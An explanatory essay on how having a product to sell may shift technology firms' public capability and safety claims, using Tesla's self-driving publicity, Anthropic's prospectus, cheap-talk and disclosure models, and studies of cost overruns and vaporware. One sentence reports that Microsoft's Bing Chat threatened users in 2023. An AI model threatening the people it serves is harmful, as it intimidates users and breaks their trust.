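# How having a product to sell shifts developers' public capability claims

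## What counts as a capability claim, and when a firm has something to sell

Companies that develop a technology are usually the main public source on what it can do, because they run most of the tests and see the failures first. They also make money when people think well of their products. Analysts, investors and regulators therefore have to decide how far to trust a developer's word. Part of that is judging whether a company's public claims about capability and safety change once it has taken customers' money or put a product on sale. The problem is an old one for drugs and medical tests, and it has since come up for self-driving cars and artificial intelligence (AI).

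Tesla describes its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, differently in its publicity and in its instructions to owners. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a video the company posted in July 2026 of Lois, a 93-year-old in San Diego who visits family and runs errands in a Tesla with FSD. "I don't have to wait for someone," she says in the video. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has written that the technology "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". On its support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla says that the software needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, and it tells owners, "Do not become complacent." In the owner's manual section *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, the company warns that a Model Y may suddenly make mistakes "that require immediate driver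 intervention".

These statements are strictly compatible, since Lois may watch the road as closely as the manual asks. But someone who has seen only the video will probably have a higher opinion of the car's abilities than someone who has read only the manual, and that higher opinion helps Tesla make a sale. Brian White, a trial lawyer who handles car crashes and so has his own interest in the matter, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would benefit most from such a car are often the least able to supervise it. Tesla was already selling the software when it addressed both audiences, so the contrast is evidence that the audience matters, but not that selling changed Tesla's claims.

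### Claims about the present, forecasts and safety claims

A capability claim is a developer's public statement about what its technology can do now or will do by some date. Claims about the present are the easiest to check. For example, Tesla says FSD changes lanes and turns left and right, and a buyer can check this on a test drive. Economists call such a statement verifiable disclosure. The firm can stay silent, but it can't get away with lying because the audience can check what it says.

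Tesla says its car can drive itself "almost anywhere" under supervision. Reliability is much harder for a buyer to check than ability. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 trips. A buyer who takes 30 trips has a 97% chance (0.999³⁰) of seeing no such mistake, and will reasonably conclude that the system works. Other claims can't be checked at all. American courts call praise "puffery" when it is so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and Tesla's March 2026 line that the software "can give you back your freedom" comes close.

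A forecast is a capability claim about the future, and nobody can score it until its date has passed. With its results for the last quarter of 2025, Tesla said it expected fully autonomous vehicles in up to half of the United States by the end of 2026, pending regulatory approval, according to Quartr's *Tesla (TSLA) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Even after that date, the forecast will be hard to score. "Up to half" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a handful of cities would arguably satisfy it, and the condition about approval gives Tesla an excuse in advance. A fair scorer would need to decide beforehand what counts as fully autonomous, how to measure half the country, and whether a regulator's refusal cancels the forecast or counts as a miss. When first made, a forecast like this is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that a speaker can make freely and that no listener can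 yet check.

Safety claims are public statements by a developer about how safe its technology is, or about what it will do to keep it safe. Tesla claims on its support page that its cars have seven times fewer major and minor collisions with FSD than without it. NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) reports that the company also claims FSD is up to nine times safer than human driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies drivers and technology at MIT, told NPR that outsiders cannot verify such claims because Tesla releases so little data. They would need collision counts and mileage for both FSD and the driving it is compared with, on similar roads, with similar drivers and the same definition of a collision. Even a sound figure would describe the safety of the software with a person supervising it, not of the software alone.

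Promises about future conduct need a different check, in which someone keeps the original text and compares it with what the company later does. In AI, the main texts of this kind are safety frameworks, in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Developers make many of their claims about the present using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models. They usually gather the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes what the developer's tests found about its abilities and risks.

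### Four stages

A firm's sales incentive is what it gains when buyers overestimate its product. A company that is only raising money has no buyers, and so no sales incentive. In October 2026, *Fortune* described the blood-testing startup Haemanthus as having patents and investors but no product. Such a firm still has good reason to impress investors, so any study of timing has to account for that motive in the period before the first sale.

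Pre-sale begins when a firm takes customers' money or binding orders for a capability that does not yet exist. The firm then owes those customers a technical result, and admitting a delay invites demands for refunds. Companies record money they have received but not yet earned as deferred revenue. Tesla's *Revenue Recognition*, an accounting note, includes access to FSD features in this category. An analyst could track the total from year to year to gauge undelivered promises, but only very roughly, because it also covers internet connectivity and maintenance.

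At launch, customers can start judging the product by their own experience as well as by the company's description. Dependence on product revenue comes later, when the firm could not pay its bills without those customers. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, has reached that point. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Customers who pay by usage supplied 80% of that, and many have made no long-term commitment, while a single equipment lease binds Anthropic to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Such a company loses a great deal if customers stop believing in the product, or if they try it and find it worse than they had heard.

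The stages apply to products more than to companies. Tesla makes most of its money selling cars, launched its Robotaxi ride service in June 2025, and was still developing its humanoid robot Optimus when it filed its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2025). Asking whether Tesla's claims changed "after it began selling" therefore requires naming the product and the date. Fundraising can also continue after sales begin. Anthropic already had billions in revenue when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

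### Buyers, investors, regulators and recruits

People buy products that sound useful and safe. According to NPR, Tesla reports more than 1.7 million active FSD subscriptions, which usually cost drivers $99 a month. Some of Tesla's publicity reaches people who especially want to believe it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Elderly People Who Can’t Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas* that earlier in 2026 a Tesla account endorsed a video about a 71-year-old Cybertruck buyer who says, "My eyes are getting bad."

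Investors pay for the prospect of large growth, but they can sue if a company misleads them, so documents written for them mix ambition with caution. In one paragraph of its annual report, Tesla states that the driver must remain "fully engaged" and that every car it delivers is "designed for autonomy". Elsewhere it says that its forward-looking statements "are not guarantees". Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) mentions the need for supervision in a footnote. Warnings like these do a company little harm. A 1995 American law protects many forecasts from lawsuits when the company attaches meaningful cautions, so a careful sentence in a filing may reflect legal advice more than doubt.

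Regulators reward caution and can punish a lack of it. Osmonbekov notes that Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the product's name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. Recruits want to hear that the work is important and that the company is sincere about it. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that staff who joined for its safety mission may leave if they feel the company is not living up to it.

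The same prospectus raises hopes of an "age of miracles" and warns of "existential risks to society". A warning that goes against the firm's interests is more likely to be sincere, but whether this one does depends on the audience. It may put off a cautious buyer, but it also implies to an investor that the technology is enormously powerful, to a recruit that the mission is serious, and to a court that nobody hid the danger.

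### Why the question is hard, and four comparisons that help

Firms that start selling usually have better technology than they had before, which is often why they can sell. Imagine a company that says its software handles 60% of some set of tasks, then begins selling, and a year later says 85%. Each claim is a sum:

claimed capability = actual capability + exaggeration

If the true figures were 50% and 75%, the claim rose by 25 points while the exaggeration stayed at 10. Anyone who tracked only how bold the statements were would wrongly attribute the increase to sales incentives rather than technical progress. Sellers also tend to have more money and press coverage, so they make more statements and more reporters check them. The number of false statements on record can therefore rise even if the proportion does not. Causation may also run the other way, since the most optimistic founders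 may be the ones who take orders earliest.

An analyst can compare a firm's claims before and after it starts selling a product. This holds the firm's habits of speech and much of its staff roughly constant. It suits forecasts well, because the error in a missed date can be measured in months. A short window around the first sale is best, because the technology has less time to change. But companies prepare launches well ahead, so the earlier claims may already be full of marketing. At most, the comparison shows that claims changed when selling began, not that selling caused the change.

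Comparing sellers with non-sellers removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole field. If a seller's exaggeration grew by 15 points in a year and a non-seller's by 5, the extra 10 points are due to selling or to some other difference between the two. But non-sellers with no stake in their claims are hard to find. Startups without a product are trying to attract investors, and universities are less independent of industry than they look. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research by Abdalla and Abdalla which found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point received funding from big technology companies or worked for them.

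If a firm describes the same product differently in public and in confidence in the same month, better technology cannot explain the difference. This comparison also comes closest to showing what the firm believed, because an internal memo that contradicts an advertisement suggests that somebody knew the advertisement was wrong. But outsiders see confidential papers mainly through lawsuits and leaks, which tend to expose the embarrassing ones. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator, and parts of its finances leaked before the public filing in October. Firms may also tailor confidential statements to their readers. A company might stress a danger to a securities regulator, to protect itself from later suits, and play it down to a safety regulator. Tesla's video and manual don't allow this comparison because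 both are public.

Exaggeration can be measured only by comparing a developer's claims with independent measurements. These usually come from third-party evaluations, tests run by someone other than the developer, which need access that developers may not give. Casper and colleagues describe how users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found in 2023 that the chatbot sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but published no report on what had caused them. This is a single case, chosen by three researchers who favour stronger disclosure rules. Testers also need good measures, and Casper and colleagues argue that standardised benchmarks are often poor proxies for real-world effects. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk, a problem they call an "evaluation gap". Computer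 Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the passage. A model can therefore match its advertised score and still disappoint its buyers. When a claim does fail a test, the result doesn't show whether the developer lied or was mistaken.

### Three views

People who have thought about developers' claims mostly hold one of three views, and they expect different results from these comparisons.

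| View | After selling begins | Public and confidential statements | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling inflates claims | Exaggeration grows | Public ones are rosier | Products fall short of the claims |
| Selling keeps claims honest | Exaggeration shrinks, at the latest by launch | Little difference, because lies are expensive | Claims hold up, especially for products already in use |
| Developers believe what they say and know more than outsiders | No jump at the first sale | They match | Developers come closer to the truth than their critics |

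Much of the dispute between the first two views is about how soon buyers can discover a false claim and how much the firm loses when they do. Buyers will notice a failed lane change within a week, but a rare failure, or a false safety figure with no published data behind it, may go undetected for years. The view that developers are sincere and well informed requires both that they believe their claims and that they know the facts. Staff who own shares and spend their days among enthusiasts may sincerely believe something false, in which case their private memos would repeat the false claims in their advertisements.

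The practical question is how much a listener should discount a claim because of who makes it. People who think selling inflates claims will want a large discount that grows with the firm's dependence on customers, while those who think developers know best will worry that a large discount throws away the most informed testimony available. People disagree most sharply about pre-sale, when customers have paid for something they cannot yet try. This looks like an ideal setting for exaggeration, but customers may also be able to sue over what the company promised them.

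## The case that selling inflates claims

On this view, a firm's claims are less trustworthy than a disinterested expert's because the firm has something to sell. Kapoor and Narayanan have made this argument against AI companies in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In a December 2024 essay with Benedikt Ströbl, they urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to industry insiders about where the technology is going.

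They grant that insiders know some things first, such as how an unreleased model performs. But several companies were close to the state of the art and some published their models, so they estimate this advantage at "at most a few months", which is minor in a three-year forecast. They also give little weight to insiders' technical skill, because universities have AI experts too, and the course of a technology also depends on business and social questions, such as how far a society will tolerate experiments on public roads. Against these advantages, they weigh insiders' "incentive to say things that are in their commercial interests" and their record of doing so.

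A sudden change in what industry insiders were saying prompted the essay. Industry leaders had long said that ever larger models would keep bringing progress. Then news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all had trouble with their next models, and many insiders began to say that the field needed a new approach. Kapoor and Narayanan took this as proof that insiders were guessing like everyone else. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, since well-informed people also change their minds, and AI has advanced enormously since. They also hadn't scored insiders' past predictions systematically, though they said such an analysis would be interesting.

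Their point about the short lead applies only to forecasts. A developer knows far more than outsiders about what its product does today and can choose what to disclose. In May 2026, at the launch of a new model and agent app, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that by Google's own account the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google released neither the prompt nor the code, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. The critics credited Google for stating the cost and accepted that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work alone for long periods. The claim may therefore be literally true and still lead most readers to overestimate the product.

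Firms can also improve opinions of their systems by disclosing less. Casper and colleagues note that before 2020 the code and methods behind most leading AI systems were broadly available, and that developers have since become more selective about what they share. AI companies gained most of their customers over the same period, but also rivals who could copy them, so the timing doesn't show whether selling or competition made them secretive.

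### The record of large construction projects

Public works give a better test than AI of whether promoters lie, because each project has a cost estimate from before its approval and a final bill to compare it with. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. They found the estimates too low so consistently that they ruled out error and attributed the pattern to "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg defines strategic misrepresentation as a tendency to "deliberately and systematically distort or misstate information for strategic purposes".

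Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, explain that projects compete for limited money, so a promoter who gives honest figures tends to lose to one who doesn't. A low cost estimate only has to be believed until the money is committed. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, set a low budget of 7 million Australian dollars for the Sydney Opera House to win approval before an election, and the building ended up costing 102 million. Cahill started construction in 1959, before the drawings were complete, and told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop the project.

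Their Toll Collect case is closer to a technology firm's pre-sale. The consortium, which included DaimlerChrysler and Deutsche Telekom, had agreed to start charging heavy trucks on German motorways in January 2003, using a system it had yet to finish. It had been too optimistic about the software, and tolling began only in 2005. The delay cost the government about €156 million a month in revenue. Politicians called for prosecutions for deceit, but the developers may have believed their own schedule.

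The weak point in Flyvbjerg's argument is that people underestimate the time and cost of their own work even when they have nothing to sell. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo describe an experiment in which psychology students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 more than they had predicted. They also cite a RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneering chemical plants, which found that construction cost more than twice the first estimates. The owners, including 3M and Texaco, made the estimates for their own use, though managers inside a company also compete for money. A technology firm probably has some of this optimism before its first sale. Only exaggeration beyond that level is evidence that selling inflates claims, and the 258 projects can't provide it because they all had promoters who wanted approval.

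In his later work, Flyvbjerg allows for both causes, proposing that deliberate distortion dominates in big projects that top managers care about, but that honest over-optimism is likely present as well. Comparing a forecast with the results of similar past projects can correct honest optimism, but addressing deceit also requires a way to hold the forecaster to account.

### What a bigger stake does to a claim

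Buyers know that sellers exaggerate, so they can allow for it and avoid being deceived. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled what happens when both sides understand this, and their model became the standard one for cheap talk.

Let a product's true quality be a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The firm sees θ and makes a statement, and a listener then forms an estimate, a. Each side wants to keep its own loss small:

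listener's loss = (a − θ)²

firm's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The listener wants to know the product's true value, while the firm wants the listener to believe it is higher by b. The sender's bias, b, measures the firm's stake. If b = 0.1, a firm whose product is worth 0.5 would most like the listener to think it is worth 0.6.

Exact figures can't stay credible in this setting. If listeners believed them, a firm whose true value is 0.5 would claim 0.6. Once listeners learned to subtract 0.1, it would claim 0.7, and so on until the figures conveyed no information. Vague statements can stay credible because a firm that wants to exaggerate has to claim a much higher category, which may be more exaggeration than it wants.

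Suppose firms say only "basic" or "advanced", and the dividing line is a quality of x. A listener who hears "basic" guesses the middle of the lower range, x/2. One who hears "advanced" guesses the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. The line holds only if a firm exactly on it has no preference between the two words, so the estimate it would most like, x + b, must lie halfway between the two guesses:

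x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the listener's estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A firm at 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3, which is much closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it voluntarily admits to being basic. A firm at 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "advanced", as does every better firm. At most two categories can work at this stake, since a third needs b to be below 1/12.

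The table lists the most informative outcome at each of four stakes. Its last column shows the share of the listener's average squared error that the firm's statement removes.

| Stake (b) | Cutoff | Estimate after "basic" | Estimate after "advanced" | Firms saying "advanced" | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 70% | 63% |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 80% | 48% |
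| 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 90% | 27% |
| 0.25 | none | none | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |

As the stake, b, grows, more firms make the flattering claim and listeners learn less from it. When b is 0.25 or higher, listeners learn nothing from any statement, and their best guess stays at 0.5, where it was before anyone spoke.

These listeners are right on average at every stake. With b = 0.1, they settle on 0.15 in 30% of cases and on 0.65 in the other 70%, which averages 0.5, the true mean. A larger stake leaves them less well informed but not too optimistic on average. For claims to mislead on average, some listeners must fail to discount them. If a firm at 0.5 says 0.6, and four listeners in five subtract the extra 0.1 while the fifth believes the claim, the average estimate is 0.52, and only the fifth listener is wrong. Anyone who argues that selling misleads the public must therefore show both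 that firms exaggerate and that part of the public believes them. A driver who has watched a Tesla video seems more likely to take such claims at face value than a fund manager does.

### Why pre-sale should be the worst stage

The computer industry uses the word "vaporware" for products that firms announce long before they exist and then deliver late or never. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) found that 47% of 123 important software products that firms had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 came out more than three months late. But lateness doesn't prove deceit. In a 1995 survey by the Standish Group, 84% of some 8,000 American software projects missed their deadline, budget or planned features.

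Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, modeled when buyers can believe such announcements. A buyer can take an existing product now or wait for a new one. The firm developing the new one knows whether it will be very good or only slightly better, and profits either way if buyers wait. If the firm has only one product to announce, it will always promise the very good version, so buyers learn nothing from the promise. If it will announce a second product later, its reputation matters. Firms with strong research teams then admit when their first product is only slightly better, so that buyers will believe them next time, while weaker firms still promise the very good version.

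Buyers can still learn something from this mixture of true and false promises. Suppose half of all new products are very good, and half of the firms with mediocre ones lie about it. Out of 100 firms, 75 will promise a very good product and 50 of those will be telling the truth, so a buyer who hears the promise should give it a 67% chance of being true. Choi and colleagues conclude that announcements always benefit buyers, even when some firms lie. This result holds only because the buyers in their model calculate that chance correctly. A buyer who believes every promise will wait for new products too often and regret it a third of the time.

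Pre-sale meets the conditions that make lying attractive in this model and adds a financial incentive. Buyers can't test the product, so they have to rely almost entirely on what the firm tells them, and the firm can lose their deposits by telling the truth. Suppose a firm holds 10,000 deposits of $1,000 and learns that it will probably miss its date. If it says so now, 3,000 customers ask for refunds and it loses $3 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 40% chance that its engineers catch up and nobody leaves, and a 60% chance that they don't and 4,000 angrier customers leave, taking $4 million. Keeping quiet therefore loses $2.4 million on average, less than the $3 million lost by disclosing the delay, even though the firm expects to be late. A firm that has already spent the deposits would keep quiet at worse odds.

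Shareholders add to the pressure. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed launch dates and found that announcing the delay cut a firm's market value by 5.25% on average. The prospect of that loss should discourage rash promises, but it also gives a firm that has already made one a reason to put off the bad news. On this account, firms that pre-sell mislead more often by failing to withdraw a date they no longer believe than by telling a new lie. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the public record would show only a forecast that turned out wrong.

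Choi and colleagues assume that buyers have no recourse when a promise fails. When depositors can get refunds or sue, a firm probably can't lie to them as freely as it can in the model.

### How rivals force a firm's hand

Competition may push a firm to exaggerate even if it would rather be accurate. Suppose two companies' software each handles 60% of some set of tasks, and one company says so while the other claims 80%. Buyers who believe both will choose the exaggerator. Buyers who have learned to take 20 points off every claim in the industry will also choose it, because they will credit it with its true 60% and the honest firm with only 40%. Unless the honest firm can prove its figure, it loses either way. Every company may therefore end up exaggerating by the same amount, even though buyers aren't fooled, because the first to stop would risk losing sales.

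Sellers have a similar incentive to give false release dates. In Levy's model in *Vaporware*, a firm that successfully gives a false date takes market share from its competitor. Firms in the model that will release an upgrade early tell the truth about the date, while later ones mislead. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* argues that a false announcement can also deter rivals from developing the same product. The US Justice Department accused IBM of announcing its System/360 computers prematurely to hurt competitors. There is also some evidence that buyers respond to announcements. Choi and colleagues cite research by Dranove and Gandal, who found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, slowed the adoption of DVDs.

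*Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) is the most direct test of how rivalry affects companies' AI claims. Ju ranked American public companies against their peers separately by how much they talked about their past AI investments in annual reports or earnings calls, and by the share of their staff with AI skills. A company that ranks higher on talk than on staff is probably overstating its use of AI, which regulators call "AI washing". The gap was wider at companies whose rivals had spent more on research. To check whether the rivals' spending was the cause, Ju looked at state tax credits that raised research spending at rivals but not at the company itself, and the result held.

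The effect is modest. A one-standard-deviation rise in pressure from rivals widened the gap by about 15% of its own standard deviation. A company that bought its AI from a supplier instead of hiring specialists would also appear to exaggerate under this measure, and pressure from rivals might well push companies to buy. The study supports the idea that firms exaggerate more when their rivals make progress, but it doesn't show how far this applies to AI developers addressing customers, because its sample is mostly firms that use AI, writing for investors.

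### Firms that have nothing to sell yet

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the first sale changes much, because a startup without a product has to impress investors, who seem capable of being credulous too. Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, raised money from the public in 1987, years before it carried a passenger. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, it told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, and the tunnel then cost double the forecast. The share price more than tripled before the overruns emerged a year and a half later, then fell to little more than a third of its starting level.

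Kapoor and Narayanan write that Ilya Sutskever had reason to praise the power of ever larger models while he was at OpenAI and the company needed to raise money. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, a startup with much less capital and no product, and had to persuade investors that it could compete with richer companies. They suggest that this may be why he began to say that the data for training larger models was running out. They are guessing at his motive, and he may just have changed his mind. But if they are right, a commercial stake can lead a person to make weaker claims as well as stronger ones, even before there are any customers.

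Firms that need investors have a reason to exaggerate before they sell anything. This answers the charge that the argument unfairly singles out firms with products, but it weakens the prediction that exaggeration jumps at the first sale. In the cheap-talk model, the effect of selling depends on how much bias investors already create. If investors give a firm a bias of 0.1 and customers add another 0.1, its statements go from removing 63% of a listener's error to removing 27%. If investors create a bias of 0.25, the firm's statements are uninformative before it sells anything, so selling can't make them less informative. Steady revenue might lower the total bias by freeing the firm from its investors.

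Selling more reliably changes the audience for a developer's claims and the consequences of correcting them. A large investor can send engineers to inspect a prototype and insist on a contract with penalties for false statements, whereas someone paying a deposit online usually sees only an advertisement. A startup that revises a forecast it gave investors may lose its next round of funding, but it doesn't owe thousands of customers refunds.

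## The case that selling keeps claims honest

Customers who can demand refunds can also test the product once they have it. Before launch, outsiders mostly see demonstrations that the firm has arranged. Afterwards, thousands of people use the product in conditions the firm didn't choose, and together they can detect problems that a single buyer would miss. If a system makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 trips, 10,000 buyers who take 30 trips each will see about 300 mistakes. If the firm had claimed one mistake in every 100,000 trips, they should have seen about three, and buyers who compare their experiences will soon find that the claim is wrong.

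A firm also has something to lose if its customers catch it exaggerating. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, a firm will voluntarily reveal even poor quality.

### How silence gives a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can leave a box unlabelled or write "at least six", but can't lie about the number. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by saying so. For the same reason, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

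The reasoning carries over to technology firms. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, each firm knows its own, and buyers can check any figure it publishes. If no firm publishes, buyers estimate every product at 50, so each firm above 50 gains by publishing. Only firms from 0 to 50 then stay silent, and buyers lower their estimate of a silent firm to 25. Now every silent firm above 25 gains by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 12.5. After ten rounds, only firms below 0.1 are still silent. Economists call this unravelling. Real buyers can reach the same conclusion without going through the rounds, by considering which firms would choose to stay silent.

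Grossman deliberately made the seller a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again, so that neither competition nor reputation would keep it from misleading them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them.

In the cheap-talk model, a firm tells buyers less as its stake in their opinion grows. Here, the firm publishes because it wants to impress buyers. The results differ because buyers can check the firm's claims here but not in the cheap-talk model. Buyers can check some claims before launch, such as an AI company's computer-checked proof of a theorem, but they need experience with the product to check most. On this view, the desire to impress buyers can improve a firm's statements after launch, even though it corrupts them before.

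Some qualities are too hard to check even then. In Grossman's example, a buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see when it breaks down. A warranty can then take the place of disclosure. If a machine is worth $10,000 to a buyer when it works and $6,000 when it breaks, a full warranty pays the $4,000 difference. This costs the firm an average of $200 per sale if 5% of its machines break, and $1,600 if 40% do. A firm that boasts of reliability but offers only partial cover gives buyers reason to think it expects to pay out often. Warranties suit supervised self-driving less well, because a driver with full cover against accidents may watch the road less carefully.

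### Where the argument breaks down

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed research on health care, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often does not happen in practice.

Evidence costs money, for one thing. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 trips, a firm needs about 3,000 trips in a row without any. Publishing the results may also help its rivals. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains how economists add such a cost, c, to the model. If all firms below some cutoff T stay silent, buyers estimate a silent firm at T/2. A firm exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so:

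T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

When publishing costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points of quality, every firm scoring below 20 on quality publishes nothing, and when it costs 50 points or more, no firm publishes.

Buyers also may not know whether a firm has any evidence to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information they could release without harming the business. As Smith explains, a manager with bad results can hide among managers who have none. If half of 100 firms have no evidence, the others will publish only if their quality is above about 41. The silent group then contains 50 firms without evidence, which average 50, and about 21 firms with bad results, which average about 21. Together they average about 41, so buyers would rate a silent firm at about 41 even if its own tests put it at 5.

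Lack of evidence becomes a less believable excuse for silence after launch. A startup may have no failure rate to report for a product that nobody has used, but a company that collects data from thousands of customers can hardly say it doesn't know. If the chance that a firm has no evidence falls from 50% to 10%, the cutoff below which firms withhold their results drops from 41 to 24.

Some buyers don't notice silence or don't think about what it means. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, players with private information could choose whether to share it with others. They shared good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not sceptical enough about the missing information. If one buyer in four ignores silence and keeps estimating 50, while the rest interpret it correctly, firms below 20 can profit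 by staying silent.

| Obstacle | Cutoff for publishing | True average of silent firms | Buyers' average estimate of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing costs 10 points | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Half of firms have no evidence | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| One buyer in four ignores silence | 20 | 10 | 20 |

As with cheap talk, the average estimate is too high only when some buyers are inattentive.

Tesla, for example, publishes a safety ratio based on collision counts but releases little of the underlying data. It must have the counts, so a lack of evidence can't explain why it withholds them. A fully sceptical buyer would assume that the data are unflattering, though Tesla may instead be keeping them from competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers. Judging by the number of FSD subscribers, the missing data don't put many buyers off.

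Even a firm that publishes a lot can choose what to publish. In one version of Milgrom's model, buyers can take in only a few facts, and the salesman gives them the most favourable ones. A buyer who knows this can partly correct for it. If a firm ran ten comparable tests and advertises scores of 92, 90 and 88, the other seven scores are presumably 88 or lower. A buyer who doesn't know how many tests the firm ran can't make that deduction. Milgrom left that case to others.

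### How much a reputation is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much a firm must stand to lose before it will keep its promises. They assumed that no court enforces those promises, and that when a firm cheats one customer, all customers hear of it and stop trusting the firm. A firm that only just covers its costs will still cheat, because it loses nothing when its customers leave. To keep a firm honest, prices must be high enough that future honest sales are worth more to it than the one-time gain from cheating.

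Let H be the profit a firm makes in each period by being honest, C the profit it makes in the single period before customers discover that it has cheated, and r the interest rate per period. Honesty pays if:

H/r > C/(1 + r), or equivalently C/H < (1 + r)/r

At an interest rate of 5% a year, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 times the usual annual profit. That is a strong deterrent, but it assumes that customers find out within a year. If they take ten years, r is the interest over a decade, about 63%, and cheating is worthwhile once it brings in 2.6 times the honest profit for those ten years. A firm in danger of collapse is also hard to deter. If it has a 50% chance of surviving each year, the multiple falls from 21 to 1.9, even when customers find out within a year. Reputation should therefore restrain claims about everyday performance much better than claims about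 rare accidents, and restrain profitable firms better than struggling ones.

Money that a firm can't recover works like a deposit that it loses when customers leave. Klein and Leffler therefore treat heavy advertising spending as a sign that a firm will keep its promises, even if the advertisements contain little information. Anthropic's equipment lease gives it a reason to impress customers this year but, by the same reasoning, also a reason to keep their trust for the next five years. Which reason matters more depends on how soon customers would discover an exaggeration.

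Customers may never connect a failure with a false claim. Dranove and Jin give the example of a driver who can't tell whether the car is at fault when its brakes wear out early. They add that experience helps little with things people seldom buy, such as open-heart surgery. There is better evidence that investors remember a manager's record. *Capital Market Consequences of Managers' Voluntary Disclosure Styles* reports that share prices react more strongly to forecasts from managers whose earlier forecasts were accurate.

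### A reason to play down the next product

Having a product on sale can make a firm more modest about its future products. If it announces that a much better version is coming, customers may stop buying the current one. People call this the Osborne effect, after the Osborne Computer Corporation, which went bankrupt in 1983 after publicly discussing successors to its portable computer. Competition from better machines also hurt the company, so it is a doubtful example of the effect.

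The losses can still be large. A firm might sell 10,000 devices a month at a profit of $200 each and announce a better model six months before it is ready. If 40% of buyers decide to wait, the firm postpones 24,000 sales. If a quarter of those buyers then choose a rival's product, it permanently loses 6,000 sales and $1.2 million in profit. A startup with nothing on sale doesn't face this risk. The developer in Choi and colleagues' vaporware model doesn't face it either, because buyers who wait for its product are putting off buying someone else's.

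The effect is probably weak for products that improve through software updates. A subscriber who will get the next version automatically has no reason to wait for it, and promising it may even persuade people to subscribe. But someone choosing a car or a robot might well wait for better hardware.

Playing down the next product is no more honest than exaggerating the current one. A firm could do both at once, and an analyst who averaged its claims might find no bias.

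### Evidence from profit forecasts

Companies' forecasts of their own profits are a good place to test whether the risk of discovery restrains them, because an audited result follows each one. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, studied 955 forecasts of annual earnings per share by 600 companies from 1996 to 2000, and published the final version of the study in 2005. The companies made these forecasts 191 days before the end of their financial year, on average. Rogers and Stocken measured the error as:

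forecast error = (forecast earnings per share − reported earnings per share) / share price

A company with a $50 share price that forecasts $2.00 and reports $1.50 has an error of 0.01. A positive error means the company was too optimistic.

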